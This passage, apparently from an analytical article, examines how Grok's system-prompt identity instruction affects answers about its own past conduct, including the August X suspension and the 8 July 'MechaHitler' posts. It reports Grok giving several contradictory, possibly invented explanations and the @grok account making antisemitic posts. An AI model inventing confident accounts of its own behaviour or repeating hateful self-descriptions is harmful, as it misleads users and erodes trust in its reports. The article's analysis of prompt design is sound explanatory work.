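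Grok's other answers support him on the second point. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* (2025) counted at least three contradictory explanations for the suspension. In one, Grok cited "inappropriate posts" that xAI had since removed, which sounds more like the events of July. BOOM found an English reply that attributed the suspension to answers "seen as antisemitic" and a French one that attributed it to statistics on homicide and race. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* also mentions technical explanations.

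Musk's comment does not show that all of Grok's explanations were wrong. He did not describe the error, and he controlled both companies. One of the explanations could have been right by chance, but users had no way to tell which.

Nobody has shown that the identity instruction contributed to this confusion, and it is not certain that @grok's prompt included it. If Grok had the instruction and followed it, it would have avoided searching, had no information about the suspension, and perhaps invented a reason. If it did search, it could have found users' guesses on X and repeated them as fact. Either way, its answers would be confident and contradictory, so the replies alone are not enough to tell whether Grok searched.

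### "Who are you?" and "What did you do?"

Because the identity instruction includes the word "behavior", it covers what Grok has done as well as who Grok is. The table applies the instruction's published wording to five questions, assuming Grok obeys it and has no other information about the events.

| Question | Does the instruction apply? | Answer available to Grok | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
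| What is your surname? | Yes, identity | None | None |
| Who made you? | Yes, identity | xAI | xAI |
| Did you call yourself "MechaHitler" on 8 July? | Yes, behaviour | "I don't know", or a mistaken denial | The @grok account did |
| Why did X suspend you in August? | Probably, if Grok treats it as a question about its behaviour | "I don't know", or a guess | No official reason; Musk called it an error |
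| What do people on X call you? | Possibly, identity | "Grok" | Various nicknames, including "MechaHitler" |

The instruction works well for the first two questions because the prompt contains the information required to answer them, but it works badly for the others because the evidence is outside the model. Grok 4's training data appears to predate these events, so its "own knowledge" cannot cover them. The direction to "represent the identity you already know" could make these answers worse, since a model may infer from a respectful self-description that it never praised Hitler.

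Grok would have trouble using even xAI's own apology. xAI published it on X, and the ban on searching makes no exception for the company's statements, although the warning about "third-party sources" doesn't cover them. The user may not learn why Grok has no answer, because the prompt discourages Grok from mentioning its instructions.

A narrower rule could separate the two kinds of question. For example:

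- For questions about your name, maker or nature, answer from this prompt and do not search.
- For questions about past actions of Grok models or the @grok account, search for company statements and reliable news reports. Attribute what you find, and do not adopt it as a description of yourself.

Under this rule, Grok would still answer "none" when asked for its surname. It could report that @grok had called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July and that xAI had apologised, if asked about that day. If asked about the August suspension, it could cite Musk's comment and say that there was no official explanation. Its sources could still be wrong, as some news reports were when they confused the 8 July posts with the surname answer.

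Willison describes two other methods that Anthropic has used in its products. The first is to write the event into the system prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls. The system prompt of a later model, Claude Opus 5, includes the dates, a link to the company's statement, and instructions to confirm what happened rather than deny it and to check for newer information when the model can search. xAI could have added a similar notice about the 8 July posts, though a notice covers only the events a company chooses to include.

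The second method is to send the model to a trusted source. Anthropic prompts Claude Code, its programming tool, to consult the official documentation when users ask what it can do, even when they phrase the question as "can you do...". Willison wished other products did the same, because he found chatbots "infuriating" when they answered questions about themselves. Documentation suits questions about features, but it would help with questions about the 8 July posts only if xAI kept an official page about them.

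Some questions would remain difficult under any of these approaches. If a user writes "return the name you called yourself on 8 July and no other text", the accurate reply is "MechaHitler", but the instruction prevents Grok from explaining that this refers to an old post by @grok. A screenshot with the question cropped out could then make it look as though Grok had answered with its own name.
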